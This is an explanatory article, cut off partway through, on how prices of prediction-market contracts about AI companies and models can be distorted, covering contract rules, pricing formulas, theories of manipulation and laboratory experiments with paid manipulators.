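# Manipulation of prediction markets about AI

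## Prediction markets, AI contracts and the ways to distort them

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Because the payment is fixed, people can read the price as the probability of the event. For decades such markets were mostly small academic projects, many of them about elections, but they are now an industry. According to figures cited in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), monthly trading at the two biggest platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026. Kalshi is a US exchange overseen by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal futures regulator. Polymarket runs on cryptocurrency and has a separate US business. Manifold, a much smaller site, uses play money.

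All three list contracts on artificial intelligence, from next month's best model to the arrival of machines that match human thought. Journalists and investors quote the prices, and some people want governments to consult them when making AI policy. Because people act on these prices, somebody may want to manipulate them.

### From a price to a probability

On 10 October 2026 Polymarket announced a "40% chance Anthropic pauses AI training by end of month" on the social network X. Anthropic makes the Claude models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) repeated the figure for investors the same day and called it "far too high for investors with exposure to AI infrastructure to ignore".

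The contract behind the announcement had two kinds of share. A Yes share pays a dollar if the pause happens, and a No share pays a dollar if it does not. A Yes share cost about 40 cents. A trader who puts the chance of a pause at 55% expects to collect 55 cents on average for each 40 cents spent, and buys Yes. Another who puts it at 20% buys No for about 60 cents and expects to collect 80. Buying Yes pushes the price of a Yes share up and buying No pushes it down, until the two sides balance. On *Anthropic IPO by __?*, its page for contracts on when Anthropic will first sell shares to the public, Polymarket tells newcomers that a share at 69 cents implies a 69% chance.

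Reading a contract's price as a probability works fairly well on average. If prices are well calibrated, about 40 of every 100 contracts priced at 40 cents should pay out. In *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, the law professors Macey and Enriques (2026) review the evidence and find prices informative and broadly well calibrated, but with a persistent error at the ends of the scale. In a study of more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts by Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, cheap contracts paid out substantially less often than their prices implied. A five-cent price on an unlikely AI event therefore probably overstates its chance.

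A market's price need not equal traders' average belief. The economist Charles Manski showed in 2006 that equating the two requires assumptions that may fail. Suppose every trader stakes the same amount, and Yes costs 40 cents and No costs 60. Four traders in ten must then be on the Yes side, and the price shows only that those four put the chance above 40% and the other six put it below. Very different beliefs can therefore produce the same price. If the four believe 41% and the six believe zero, the average belief is about 16%. If the four are certain and the six believe 39%, the average is about 63%.

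Prices for distant events can also stay too high. Someone who thinks a five-cent contract on an event in 2031 is worth two cents must lock up 95 cents for years to earn five, and few people bother. A contract's price refers only to the event as its written rules define it. Those rules determine what counts as a "pause" in training, for example, and a headline leaves them out.

### Order books, automated market makers and liquidity

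Kalshi and Polymarket both match traders through an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. In early November 2026 Polymarket offered a contract on whether Anthropic would go public by 20 November. Yes cost 45 cents and No cost 62. Since one Yes and one No together always pay a dollar, an offer to sell No at 62 cents amounts to an offer to buy Yes at 38. The gap between 38 and 45 is the spread, and the 42% on the page was its midpoint, rounded. For 23 November the spread ran from 35 cents to 62, and the page showed 49%, although nobody was offering to trade at that price. In a thin market the published probability can be a price that no buyer or seller has agreed to. A trader could also raise the midpoint by posting a higher offer to buy, at the risk that a seller accepts it.

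How much a purchase moves the price depends on how many shares are for sale at each price. For example, an order book might have 500 Yes shares for sale at 45 cents, 500 at 48, 500 at 55, and the next offer at 60. A buyer of 100 shares pays 45 cents each and leaves the price unchanged. A buyer of 1,500 shares pays $740 for the first three offers, and the cheapest remaining share costs 60 cents. Liquidity is how much money it takes to move a price by a given amount.

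If the true chance is 40%, the 1,500 shares the buyer got for $740 are worth $600 on average, so the push has an expected cost of about $140. The next section gives formulas for such costs.

An automated market maker replaces the waiting offers with a rule that always quotes a price, raising it a little after each purchase of Yes and lowering it after each purchase of No. A sponsor puts up the money that pays the winners and may lose some of it to better-informed traders, so the sponsor's money subsidizes information. The more money the sponsor commits, the less any one trade shifts the price. Manifold uses this method, which suits questions with few traders because nobody has to wait for a counterparty. After a distorting trade, however, the quoted price stays where it is until someone trades the other way.

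People often confuse liquidity with volume, the total amount that has changed hands. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, a June 2026 listing of contracts on a public ranking of AI models, put one contract's volume at $31,000 and its liquidity at about $5,000. Trading in all five contracts had totaled $38 over the previous day. A would-be manipulator cares about liquidity and about who might trade against them.

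### AI contracts in late 2026

The contracts that recur most regularly are about which model is best. They settle by the rankings on Arena, formerly LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users which of two responses they prefer. Under Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* terms, a contract names one model and pays if that model is "the top-ranked LLM model by Rank (UB)" at 10:00 a.m. Eastern time on a set date. "UB" stands for upper bound. A model's rank counts only the rivals that beat it by more than statistical noise, so several models can share first place. Ties go to the model with the higher score, then the one with more votes, then the one released earlier.

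Polymarket's main version lists companies instead, and is settled by the ranking at noon. If companies are still tied on unrounded scores, the one that comes first alphabetically wins. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* reproduces an example from the rules in which Google would beat xAI.

These details change who wins. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) records that Google won Polymarket's October 2026 contract while all three models on Kalshi's list lost, because the list omitted the model that came first. The same thing happened on Kalshi in July and September. Contracts also differ in the dates they cover. Under Kalshi's *TOPAI* terms, a company wins if it holds sole first place on any single day in the period. Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20?* covers a contract on one named day, which groups all unlisted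 models as "Other".

Release-date contracts pay if a company makes a named model public before a deadline. Under Kalshi's terms, the company itself is the source used to settle these contracts, so the firm whose conduct people are betting on also supplies the information that decides the bet.

A wider group of contracts covers company events. Traders could bet on both the date of Anthropic's share sale and the company's valuation. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* split the possible values into brackets, and the bracket from $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion stood at 66% at one point in November. Under Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* terms, a contract on a pause in AI development resolves based on announcements by xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind and reporting in The New York Times. Manifold users have combined dozens of topics into one question for 2026, including whether Sam Altman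 would stay chief executive of OpenAI all year, whether ChatGPT would carry advertisements, and scores on mathematics benchmarks.

Wording matters most in contracts on long-run questions about capability. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* reproduces a Kalshi contract on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can handle any intellectual task a person can. It pays if any company officially announces that it has achieved AGI; claims of "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" systems don't count. In June 2026 the price for an announcement before 2029 was 64 cents. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* requires that someone both create such a system and announce it, and stood at 15% in May. The deadlines are a year apart, which explains some of the gap, but a company can also announce AGI without building it. Even without manipulation, then, the Kalshi price does not measure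 the chance of AGI.

### Who would gain from moving a price

An AI company gains from looking like the leader, because a high price on "best model next month" advertises it to customers, recruits and investors. A high price on its valuation matters most in the weeks before a share sale. The Chinese journalist 陶 (2026) reports in *越来越多人看跌Anthropic* ("More and more people are bearish on Anthropic") that many media outlets and analysts began treating prediction-market prices as a guide to large share sales after Polymarket traders correctly expected SpaceX to close its first day above $2 trillion. A company that could keep the prediction-market price on its valuation high for two weeks might win better terms from investors who had read about it, while a rival or a short seller would want that price low.

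An investor could profit from distorting these markets without having a stake in the AI company itself. Someone who has bet against chip makers profits if the stock market comes to believe that a large buyer of computing power is about to stop training, and a headline reporting 40% odds could help create that belief. The contracts are close enough to the stock market to worry lawyers. According to The Information, bets on events that affect a company's finances, such as the release of an AI model, fall into a grey area and could come under the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator.

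Campaigners can use market prices as political evidence. People who want strict AI regulation would welcome high prices on dangerous capabilities or on a pause, and opponents of regulation would welcome low ones. Commentators already use such prices to judge policy. When the US government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's forecasting column, used prediction markets to assess the damage. Polymarket's chance of Anthropic being valued above $500 billion in 2026 had dropped from 90% to 76% and then recovered to 83%, which the column took as a sign that the label had little effect. Nothing suggests that anyone manipulated that price, but a few well-timed purchases would have supported the same conclusion.

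Traders who already hold bets have the most direct motive for manipulation. A trader with a large stake in one Anthropic contract may want to move the price of a smaller, more thinly traded one that other people treat as evidence, or to raise a price long enough to sell at the peak. For companies and campaigners, the motive is inferred from what they would gain, and it does not show that they have tried to manipulate a market.

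### Four things that people call manipulation

People use the word "manipulation" for pushing the price, changing what a contract settles on, trading on inside information, and faking volume. Each affects a forecast differently.

Settlement manipulation means changing the figure, ranking or ruling that decides whether a contract pays. Dai and colleagues studied it in Polymarket contracts on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise over five minutes, where some holders seem to have traded Bitcoin itself in the last seconds to tip the result. The equivalent for AI contracts would be tampering with Arena's ranking, whose weaknesses a later section covers. If traders expect the tampering, they will price it in, and the contract may still predict its own payout well, but it will be a worse guide to which model is best, which is what most readers want to know. Traders who don't expect it will be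 wrong about the payout too.

Insider trading, meaning trading on confidential information in breach of a duty, usually makes the price more accurate. Macey and Enriques point to the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, when one candidate's price rose from about 2% to more than 70% in the hours before the announcement, and describe this as the market doing its job. The people on the other side of the trade lose money, and if enough of them leave, prices can become less accurate later. This effect may be larger than it looks, since in research that Macey and Enriques summarise, ordinary traders' losses pay for the work of the roughly 3% of accounts that keep prices accurate, mostly by analysing public information. Platforms forbid insider trading anyway. For example, the Kalshi terms in Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?* bar anyone with material non-public information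 from trading. An engineer who buys because they know the launch date is an insider trader, while an executive who buys and then delays the launch to win the bet is manipulating the settlement.

Wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or with partners, makes a market look busier than it is. Macey and Enriques cite an estimate that it accounts for about a quarter of Polymarket's historical volume. They argue that it mostly has nothing to do with prices, because traders do it to earn the rewards that platforms give for activity, and platforms gain from looking popular. The forecast itself may therefore be no worse, but readers can misjudge how far to trust it. Polymarket tells visitors that heavy trading helps to ensure odds "informed by a deep pool of market participants", and anyone who believes this will put too much trust in a price backed by fake volume.

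Price manipulation is trading to move the price rather than because the trader thinks it is wrong, and it makes the forecast less accurate for as long as it lasts. Macey and Enriques consider it usually self-defeating. They argue that nobody can buy up the whole supply, because the platform creates new shares whenever a buyer and a seller agree, and that there is no official closing price to rig. Their argument is strongest against a manipulator who hopes to make money on the contract itself, and weaker against one who will accept a loss to get a headline. A headline or screenshot also records the price at one moment, much as a closing price does.

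The main defence against manipulation is that anyone who knows better can profit from a wrong price. Researchers use "reversion" to mean the share of an artificial price change that later trading undoes. An artificial change can be hard to spot, because real news moves prices just as sharply. By 陶's reckoning, the Polymarket chance that Anthropic would end its first day of trading worth less than $1.25 trillion rose from about 2.4% to about 36% in one week of November 2026, as the company cut the price range for its shares. Someone who saw only the chart could not have told whether news or manipulation caused the rise.

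For any AI contract, the main questions are how far a determined trader can move the price, how long the change lasts, how much it costs the trader, and whether the people relying on the price notice.

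## What theory says about moving a price and moving it back

Whether a distorted price lasts depends on what one trader must pay to push it and what other traders can earn by pushing it back. On an order book, both amounts depend on the offers open at the time. An automated market maker sets every price by a formula, so anyone can calculate both in advance. Economists agree on these calculations but disagree about what the other traders will do, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much those traders know and how much money they can bet.

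### What a push costs

Manifold sets its prices with a version of the constant product rule. The market maker holds reserves of Yes and No shares, and the price of Yes is the No reserve divided by the sum of the two reserves. With 1,000 shares of each, the price of Yes is 50%.

Suppose a trader spends 105.5 units of currency on Yes. The market maker turns the money into 105.5 new Yes shares and 105.5 new No shares, which it can do because one of each always pays exactly one unit. It then gives the trader Yes shares until the product of its two reserves is back to 1,000,000, its value before the trade. The No reserve is now 1,105.5, so the Yes reserve falls to about 904.5 and the trader gets 201 shares. The new price is 1,105.5 divided by 2,010, or 55%. If 50% was the right probability, the 201 shares are worth 100.5 units on average, so the trader's expected loss is about five units. Rasooly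 and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, explain that Manifold adds one parameter to this rule so that a question can open at a price other than 50% without wasting shares.

The other standard formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, devised by the economist Robin Hanson. It works as a reward for forecasters. A trader who moves the probability from p0 to p1 ends up with b × ln(p1/p0) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm and b is a number the sponsor chooses. A larger b means more liquidity. When the trader pushes the price up, the second amount is negative. It is the most the trader can lose, and therefore what the trader pays up front:

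cost = b × ln((1 − p0)/(1 − p1))

Now suppose p0 was the true probability. The trader wins b × ln(p1/p0) with probability p0 and loses the whole cost with probability 1 − p0, so on average the push loses:

expected loss = b × [p0 × ln(p0/p1) + (1 − p0) × ln((1 − p0)/(1 − p1))]

The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p1 from p0, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. It is zero when the two are equal and grows without limit as p1 approaches 100%.

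With b at $10,000, a trader who pushes a contract from 30% to 60% pays 10,000 × ln(0.7/0.4), or about $5,600, for about 12,500 Yes shares. If the event happens, the trader makes a profit of about $6,930. If the true probability is 30%, the trader loses about $1,840 on average (0.7 × $5,600 − 0.3 × $6,930). Pushing the price from 30% to other targets costs the following amounts.

| Push from 30% to | Paid up front | Yes shares bought | Expected loss if 30% is right |
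|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $741 | 2,283 | $56 |
| 40% | $1,542 | 4,418 | $216 |
| 60% | $5,596 | 12,528 | $1,838 |
| 90% | $19,459 | 30,445 | $10,326 |

The expected loss from a small push is very low and grows roughly with the square of the distance, so moving the price ten points loses about four times as much as moving it five. Near 50%, the logarithmic and constant product formulas give almost the same cost. Moving the price from 50% to 55% costs 105.4 units in a logarithmic market with b = 1,000, and almost the same in a constant product market with reserves of 1,000. The difference is larger near the ends of the scale. Going from 50% to 99% costs about 3,900 units under the logarithmic rule and about 8,950 under constant product.

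These loss figures are correct only if the starting price was right. The buyer in the example paid an average of 44.7 cents a share, so if the true chance was 45%, the push would make a small profit on average. A company that believes the market underrates it may therefore see buying its own contract as both a fair bet and an advertisement.

The expected loss of $1,840 covers only one push. If traders who still believe 30% buy No until the price is back where it began, the manipulator must stake another $5,600 to restore 60%, and can expect to lose another $1,840. After ten rounds the expected loss is about $18,400, and $56,000 is tied up until the contract settles. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected gain of the traders who pushed the price back equals the manipulator's expected loss, because the market maker ends each round in the position where it started.

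Correcting the price takes capital too. Pushing it from 60% back to 30% means buying about $6,930 of No shares for an expected profit of $1,840, a return of 27%. That is very attractive if the contract settles next month, but if it settles in five years, the return is less than 5% a year, which a trader might earn elsewhere with less risk. The return is even lower on the last few points. Moving the price from 35% to 30% requires a stake of about $1,540 and earns $56 on average, before any fees. A distortion of a few points can therefore persist even when every trader knows the price is wrong.

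### When manipulators attract better-informed opponents

The manipulator's losses are other people's profits, and Hanson and Oprea (2009) showed in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* how those profits could make prices more accurate. They started from a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985, in which one trader knows something about an asset's value and others, called noise traders, buy and sell for reasons unrelated to it. Competing dealers see only the total of everyone's orders and set the price at their best estimate of the asset's value given that total. A large total might reflect good news or noise, so the dealers raise the price only part of the way toward what good news would justify.

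If the amount of noise doubles, each order moves the price half as much. The informed trader responds by betting twice as much and expects twice the profit. In Kyle's original version, the price is exactly as accurate as before because the extra informed trading offsets the extra noise.

In Hanson and Oprea's model, traders choose how much effort to put into gathering information, and one of them is a manipulator. The manipulator wants to make money on trades but also wants the price to be near a target, and minds a gap between the two more and more as it widens. The other traders know that the manipulator exists and how much the manipulator cares about the target, but not what the target is.

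Suppose the dealers expect the manipulator to buy 1,000 Yes shares. They subtract 1,000 from the total before drawing any conclusion. If the manipulator does buy 1,000, the price stays where it was. If it buys 1,500, the extra 500 look partly like good news and the price rises. If it buys only 600, the shortfall looks like bad news and the price drops. These errors cancel on average, so the average target has no effect on prices in the model. A company that everybody expects to prop up its own contract would have to keep buying just to stop the price from falling.

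The remaining uncertainty about the manipulator's target acts like additional noise to everyone else. It raises the profit from knowing the truth, so traders pay for more research, which can make the price more accurate than it would have been without a manipulator. Hanson and Oprea circulated this argument in 2004 as *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, but the published title used the weaker phrase "can aid".

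Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Rah Price Manipulators* answers Matt Yglesias, who had argued that coal and oil interests would happily lose money on a climate futures market if a misleading price undercut clean-energy legislation. Hanson replied that such money would be good for the market, because before anyone trades, the prospect of manipulators improves the price on average. He accepted that once a particular manipulator has bought, the price can be too high, provided that others think this buyer might know something and misjudge how eager the buyer is to move the price. A policymaker who consults prices every week for years therefore benefits from the average improvement, but someone who sees one headline may see a distorted price.

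The result also rests on many assumptions. Among other things, traders don't mind risk, have no budget limits and pay no trading costs, and there is a single manipulator whose strength of feeling is common knowledge. Hanson and Oprea themselves wrote that one could reasonably question the model's empirical relevance. A reader who worked in software quoted the assumptions in a comment on Overcoming Bias, and complained that a model with unlimited budgets shows only that the market works in the best case. Hanson replied that no useful model is fully realistic, and that the theory and the laboratory evidence together create at least a presumption against expecting disaster.

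For AI contracts, the doubtful assumption is often that traders can learn more by working harder. It plausibly holds for a contract on the Arena ranking, because the votes and scores are public and someone who spends a week on the statistics can forecast next month's leader better than a casual bettor can. A manipulator who puts $50,000 into the wrong side makes that work more profitable. For a contract on a model's release date, the facts that matter are inside the company and outside traders can't learn them through more work, so the extra profit for informed traders goes mostly to employees.

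Another commenter asked how an insider could move a price to 64% if the market can resist a manipulator who wants 66%. In the commenter's example, casual thought suggests 60%, careful research suggests 65%, and the insider has data that make 64% the best estimate. Hanson replied that other traders cannot tell the insider from the manipulator after the fact. They have to respond to an average of the people who might be behind the order, so any suspicion of manipulation also makes them give less weight to a trader who has real information. This does little harm in a market where many people can do the research, but it can do a lot where one person holds the only good information.

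The argument also does not show how quickly a manipulated price would be corrected, because it compares markets after everybody has adjusted to the possibility of manipulation. Finding the researchers, or persuading them to open an account, may take longer than the manipulator needs.

### Why a push can last

Rasooly and Rozzi dropped the assumption of unlimited money and followed the price step by step after someone pushed it. Their traders are risk-averse, start with equal funds, and hold different opinions about the probability. They all trade with a constant product market maker and understand that their bets move the price.

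When someone pushes the price up, every other trader's best response pushes it back down. Traders who think the new price is still too low hold less Yes because it now costs more. Those whose estimate lies between the old and new prices switch from Yes to No. Those who already thought the old price was too high buy more No. How far the price falls depends on how much each trader is willing to risk.

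Suppose a trader has 100 units and thinks Yes has a 40% chance. If we ignore the small effect of this trader's bets on the price, the best bet at a price of 50% is 20 units on No, under the type of risk aversion that Rasooly and Rozzi simulated. After a push to 55%, the best bet is about 27 units. The trader has noticed the mistake but adds only about seven of the remaining 80 units. Keeping the rest is sensible because, by the trader's own estimate, No still has a 40% chance of losing.

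The baseline simulation has 11 such traders with 100 units each, and their beliefs are spaced evenly from 0% to 100%. The market maker's reserves are 1,000 of each share, so pushing the price from 50% to 55% takes the 105.5 units calculated above. One trader at a time, picked at random, then adjusts. Averaged over 10,000 runs, the price fell back quickly at first, then more slowly, and settled at roughly 53%, a reversion of about 40%. With more traders, and so more money, the price came back faster and further.

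How much traders learn from the price matters even more. Rasooly and Rozzi, following Manski, assume that each trader moves part of the way from a private opinion toward the market price. This is reasonable, because the price may reflect things the trader doesn't know, but it also means that the push changes traders' beliefs. In the example, a trader who gives the price half the weight adds about 3.6 units to the bet instead of seven. If everyone takes the price as the truth, they all think 55% is fair, nobody has a reason to trade, and the price doesn't revert.

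If all the traders start out believing 50%, moving the price away from 50% is especially hard. Most people who follow AI would give similar answers about which company currently leads a public leaderboard, but their estimates for the arrival of AGI are spread over decades. On this model, the effect of manipulation should therefore last longer in an AGI contract than in a leaderboard contract.

In the model, deeper markets are not always safer, contrary to the usual advice. Larger market-maker reserves make a five-point push more expensive, but they also make it more expensive to undo, so traders undo less of it if their own funds haven't grown to match. Rasooly and Rozzi say an expensive trade may also look better informed and so persuade more people. They suspect that very large pushes fail because no one finds them credible, which would make medium-sized pushes the most durable. This remains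 a conjecture, because their simulations varied the traders but kept the push at five points. They then tested the model's main predictions in a field experiment, described in a later section.

Nobody in this model has access to the truth. The starting price is just the point where differing opinions balance, so the model can describe how far a price returns but not whether it returns to the right number. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) includes a true value in its agent-based model of betting on an election, a simulation in which many traders each follow simple rules. In every round, each trader receives a noisy reading of the true state of the race, blends it with an existing opinion, and places the order that suits their budget and taste for risk. A central market matches the orders, as on an exchange, and the price moves with the balance of buying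 and selling.

Smart and colleagues then added a large trader, or whale, who always believes the probability is 60%, while the true value starts at 50%. Under their settings, the whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error. With 100 other traders, that is about 67 times the others' average budget. They take this as evidence that the market is resilient unless one participant is extremely large.

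Their own formula makes the threshold look less reassuring. Each trader's order is proportional to budget times the gap between belief and price, and the price settles where the orders cancel out. It is therefore an average of everybody's beliefs, weighted by money, and the error it contains is:

price error = large trader's share of capital × error in the large trader's belief

If a mildly mistaken trader has 40% of the money and a belief that is wrong by ten points, the price is off by four points. A manipulator who wants a headline can bet as if they held a much more extreme belief. Someone who bets as if the event were certain, when its true chance is 50%, distorts the price by five points with only 10% of the money, and by 20 points with 40% of it.

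Under the formula, the error lasts as long as the large trader keeps the same share of the capital and goes on betting the same way. Smart and colleagues call the distortion temporary. A large trader who buys above the true value loses money on average to the others, which should reduce the trader's share of the capital and therefore their influence. But contracts pay only at settlement, and a trader with fresh funds can hold the price up until then.

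How quickly the price recovers depends partly on how the other traders behave. If they are stubborn, giving most of the weight to their old opinions, errors fade slowly. If they herd, moving their opinions toward the market price, the manipulation also changes their beliefs, as in the model of Rasooly and Rozzi. In simulations with a large trader holding 30% of the money, though, weak and moderate herding made little difference to the recovery. With the strongest herding, where traders relied entirely on the price, the error shrank more slowly and the price swung back and forth.

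Smart and colleagues found, as Hanson and Oprea would expect, that the large trader's presence raised the typical returns of well-informed traders. In Hanson and Oprea's model those profits pay for more research, but in the simulation the number of traders and their skill are fixed, so the profits attract no new traders. A real market falls somewhere between the two, depending on how long the contract has to run and whether outsiders notice the opportunity.

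In the simulation, every trader also gets a fresh, independent, roughly accurate signal of the truth in every round, an advantage that many AI contracts lack. Polls provide such a signal for elections, but people trading on whether a company will pause training have only rumours, some of them prompted by the price.

### When others can see through the motive

In these models, the large trader either holds a mistaken belief or simply wants a certain price. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, first presented in 2011, Chen, Gao and colleagues instead modelled a trader who has real information and also earns money elsewhere if the price is high. In their example, a public health agency runs a market on how bad the flu season will be and buys vaccine according to the final price. A vaccine maker knows something useful about the season, but it also gains from a high price however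 bad it expects the season to be.

The model has two traders, Alice and Bob, in a market with the logarithmic rule. Each privately receives good news, which means the event is more likely, or bad news. Alice trades first and Bob trades last, and Alice receives an outside payment that rises with the final price. Bob knows the terms of the payment and has to infer Alice's news from her trade.

In one of their examples, Alice's news alone would justify a price of 64% if it is good and 54% if it is bad. To put this in dollars, suppose b is $10,000 and Alice's outside payment is $100 for each percentage point of the final price. If Bob believes Alice has good news, he leaves the price ten points higher than he otherwise would, which is worth $1,000 to her. Moving the price to 64% when her news is bad loses her only about $210 in expectation. So if Bob trusted her trades, she would always trade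 as if her news were good, and honest trading breaks down.

Alice's information can still reach Bob, though at a cost to her. The further she pushes the price above her honest estimate, the more she expects to lose, and the loss is larger when her news is bad because the exaggerated bet fails more often. In this example, pushing the price to about 75% would cost her $1,000 on average if her news were bad, which cancels the gain from fooling Bob. With good news, the same push costs her about $280. She can therefore prove that her news is good by buying up to 75%. Bob understands this, infers that her honest estimate is 64%, and corrects the price accordingly. When her news is bad, she trades to 54%. The final price reflects everything that both of them know, and Bob profits from Alice's overpayment. Chen and colleagues compare this to the economist Michael Spence's account of education, in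 which able workers show their ability by taking burdensome courses that would be a greater burden for less able workers.

This works only if Alice is willing to push the price further when her news is good than when it is bad. Chen and colleagues proved that this condition always holds when her news and Bob's are independent. When the two are correlated it can fail, because fooling Bob may be worth far more to Alice when her news is bad, and then no push she could afford with good news would convince him. The pricing formula also matters. Under the logarithmic rule, the cost of exaggerating has no upper limit, so there is always a price that nobody with bad news would push to. Some other scoring rules cap the possible loss, so a large enough outside payment would make any price worthwhile for a trader with bad news.

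Even where a decodable outcome exists, the traders may not reach it. In the example above, where Alice gets good news nine times in ten, another stable pattern is for her to trade to 64% whatever her news is, so that Bob learns nothing from her trade. Chen and colleagues argue that traders are more likely to settle on an informative pattern, partly because some of the beliefs Bob would need to hold in the uninformative ones are unreasonable, but they don't prove that traders will do so.

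The outside payment may also come from another bet. Chen and colleagues discuss work by Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami, who modelled a trader active in two markets on related events. The trader misleads others in one market, then profits in the other by correcting their mistake. Someone with a large position in contracts on Anthropic's valuation could in principle use a thinly traded contract on the company's listing date this way.

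In the basic model, Bob always trades after Alice and before anybody uses the price, so he can correct her effect on it. If Alice traded last, Bob would have no trade of hers to decode, and her effect on the price would remain. A platform that is open all day has no fixed last trade, but a manipulator who knows when a newsletter goes out, or when an agency will read the price, can arrange to be the last to buy before then.

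Chen and colleagues also asked what happens when Bob doesn't know whether Alice has an outside payment. If the payment is large enough, even a tiny chance of it prevents the price from being fully informative. An honest Alice with good news would move the price to 64%, and an Alice with bad news and a hidden payment would gain by doing the same. Bob can't tell them apart, so he discounts both trades, though he need not discount them much if hidden payments are rare.

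In Hanson and Oprea's theory, doubt about the manipulator creates profits that pay for research, whereas in Chen and colleagues' theory it destroys information. The theories differ because Hanson and Oprea's traders can research the truth themselves, while Alice's news is available only from Alice. If OpenAI openly bought its own release-date contract, other traders could allow for its motive. But Polymarket's accounts are pseudonymous, as Smart and colleagues point out, so a heavy buyer could be an engineer who has seen the schedule, someone spending a marketing budget or a gambler with a hunch, and outside research may not reveal which.

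## Laboratory experiments with paid manipulators

Economists can test these theories in a laboratory, where they know the right price and decide who has a reason to distort it. The experimenter gives each subject a private clue about what an asset will pay, lets the subjects trade for a few minutes, and compares the market price with the price the combined clues justify. In some sessions, the experimenter also pays one or more traders if the price is high or misleading. If prices in those sessions are less accurate than in otherwise identical ones, the paid traders are the likely cause. Researchers can't make that comparison for a contract on an AI company, because nobody knows what its price should have been.

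*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) tests whether trading moves a price toward the value implied by all the traders' clues combined, and whether a manipulator can stop it. A share pays 100 units of experimental money if a hidden event is Black and nothing if it is White, and the two are equally likely. Each of eight traders sees a shade of gray that indicates the right event two times in three. A dark shade doubles the odds of Black and a light one halves them, so a trader who has seen only one dark shade should value the share at 67. If six traders see dark and two see light, the light shades cancel two of the dark ones, and the remaining four make the odds of Black 16 to 1. The share is then worth 94, although no trader's own clue justifies paying more than 67.

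### Bonuses for a high price

Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published an influential early test in 2006. They used a market design that Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder had devised in the 1980s, in which an asset pays one of three amounts. Half the traders are told one amount it will not pay and the rest are told the other, so together they have enough information to identify the payoff. The experimenters promised some traders a bonus that rose with the median trading price. Those traders bid higher, as expected, but prices stayed as accurate as before. The other traders knew that the bonus rewarded higher prices and allowed for it.

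That result fits one part of Hanson and Oprea's theory, in which traders correct for the manipulation they expect. The subjects had only the clues they were given, so the result provides little evidence about the other part, in which the chance to profit from a manipulator leads traders to do more research.

Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008), in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, tested whether manipulators could fool people who only watch the price. They added observers who had no clues, could not trade, and earned a fixed sum for correctly guessing whether the asset would pay 0 or 100. The manipulators all had the same target value, unrelated to the true one, and their bonus rose with the share of observers who guessed it. The manipulators tried to move prices, but Oprea and colleagues found no evidence that observers' forecasts got worse.

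Both experiments were easy tests for the markets to pass. The manipulators kept their trading profits and losses on top of the bonus, so a misleading trade could cost them money. Several manipulators also shared the benefit of a distorted price, so each could hope that another would pay to distort it. The observer experiment also used a coarse measure of harm. An observer who puts the chance at 60% gives the same answer as one who puts it at 99%, so a manipulator could have removed most of the observers' confidence without changing any of their guesses.

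### A robot that buys early and sells late

A manipulator may also want to fool other traders and profit from their mistakes. Veiga and Vorsatz (2008), in *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, programmed a robot to do this in a market like Plott and Sunder's, with an asset worth 125, 375 or 525 units. Twenty-five seconds into each five-minute round, the robot began to outbid everyone else, until it had bought ten of the subjects' 48 shares. Then it sold those ten and four of its own. Subjects knew that a robot with no information about the asset was trading, but they did not know its pattern.

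The experiment used 432 students in 36 sessions, and the robot traded in half of the sessions. The robot never changed the final price by a statistically significant amount. It raised the average price over the round in one situation, when the asset had its lowest value and four of the twelve subjects knew that value exactly. The average was then 303 with the robot and 234 without it. Because some traders knew the value, the others could mistake the robot's purchases for informed buying. By the last trade, the prices were 237 with the robot and 213 without it, a difference that chance could explain.

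This was the only significant difference in nine comparisons of average prices. Even if the robot had no effect, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one such result in nine tests. But an earlier experiment by the same pair makes chance a less likely explanation. There, each subject started with two shares instead of four, only three subjects knew the value, and the robot also raised the final price when the asset was worth little. The robot bought ten shares in both experiments, but its purchase had a larger effect in the earlier one, where the market was thinner.

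The robot, which followed a fixed script and had no information, also made money. It earned between 1,391 and 1,502 units a round, depending on how much the human traders knew. That was 2% to 10% more than the 1,367 anyone could have had by not trading, which contrasts with Macey and Enriques's view that price manipulation is usually self-defeating. Subjects without information earned less when the robot was in the market.

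### A manipulator with a third of the money

Deck and colleagues designed their experiment to favor the manipulator. Only one manipulator was active at a time, so none could leave the work to another. The manipulator had 1,200 units to trade with and each of the eight ordinary traders had 300, which gave the manipulator a third of all the money. Manipulators learned the true event before trading began, and their trading profits and losses did not count toward their pay. The experimenters chose them from the traders in an earlier session, taking the first, third, fifth and seventh highest earners. The other traders knew that a manipulator might be active but not in which periods.

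Forecasters watched the market and divided 100 units between Black and White. The payoffs rewarded them for showing how confident they were. For example, a forecaster who put the chance of Black at 80% did best by investing 85 units in it. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much the forecasters invested in the wrong event. The manipulator earned $6.25 for the period if they split their units evenly, as they would with no information, and $12.50 if they put everything on the wrong event.

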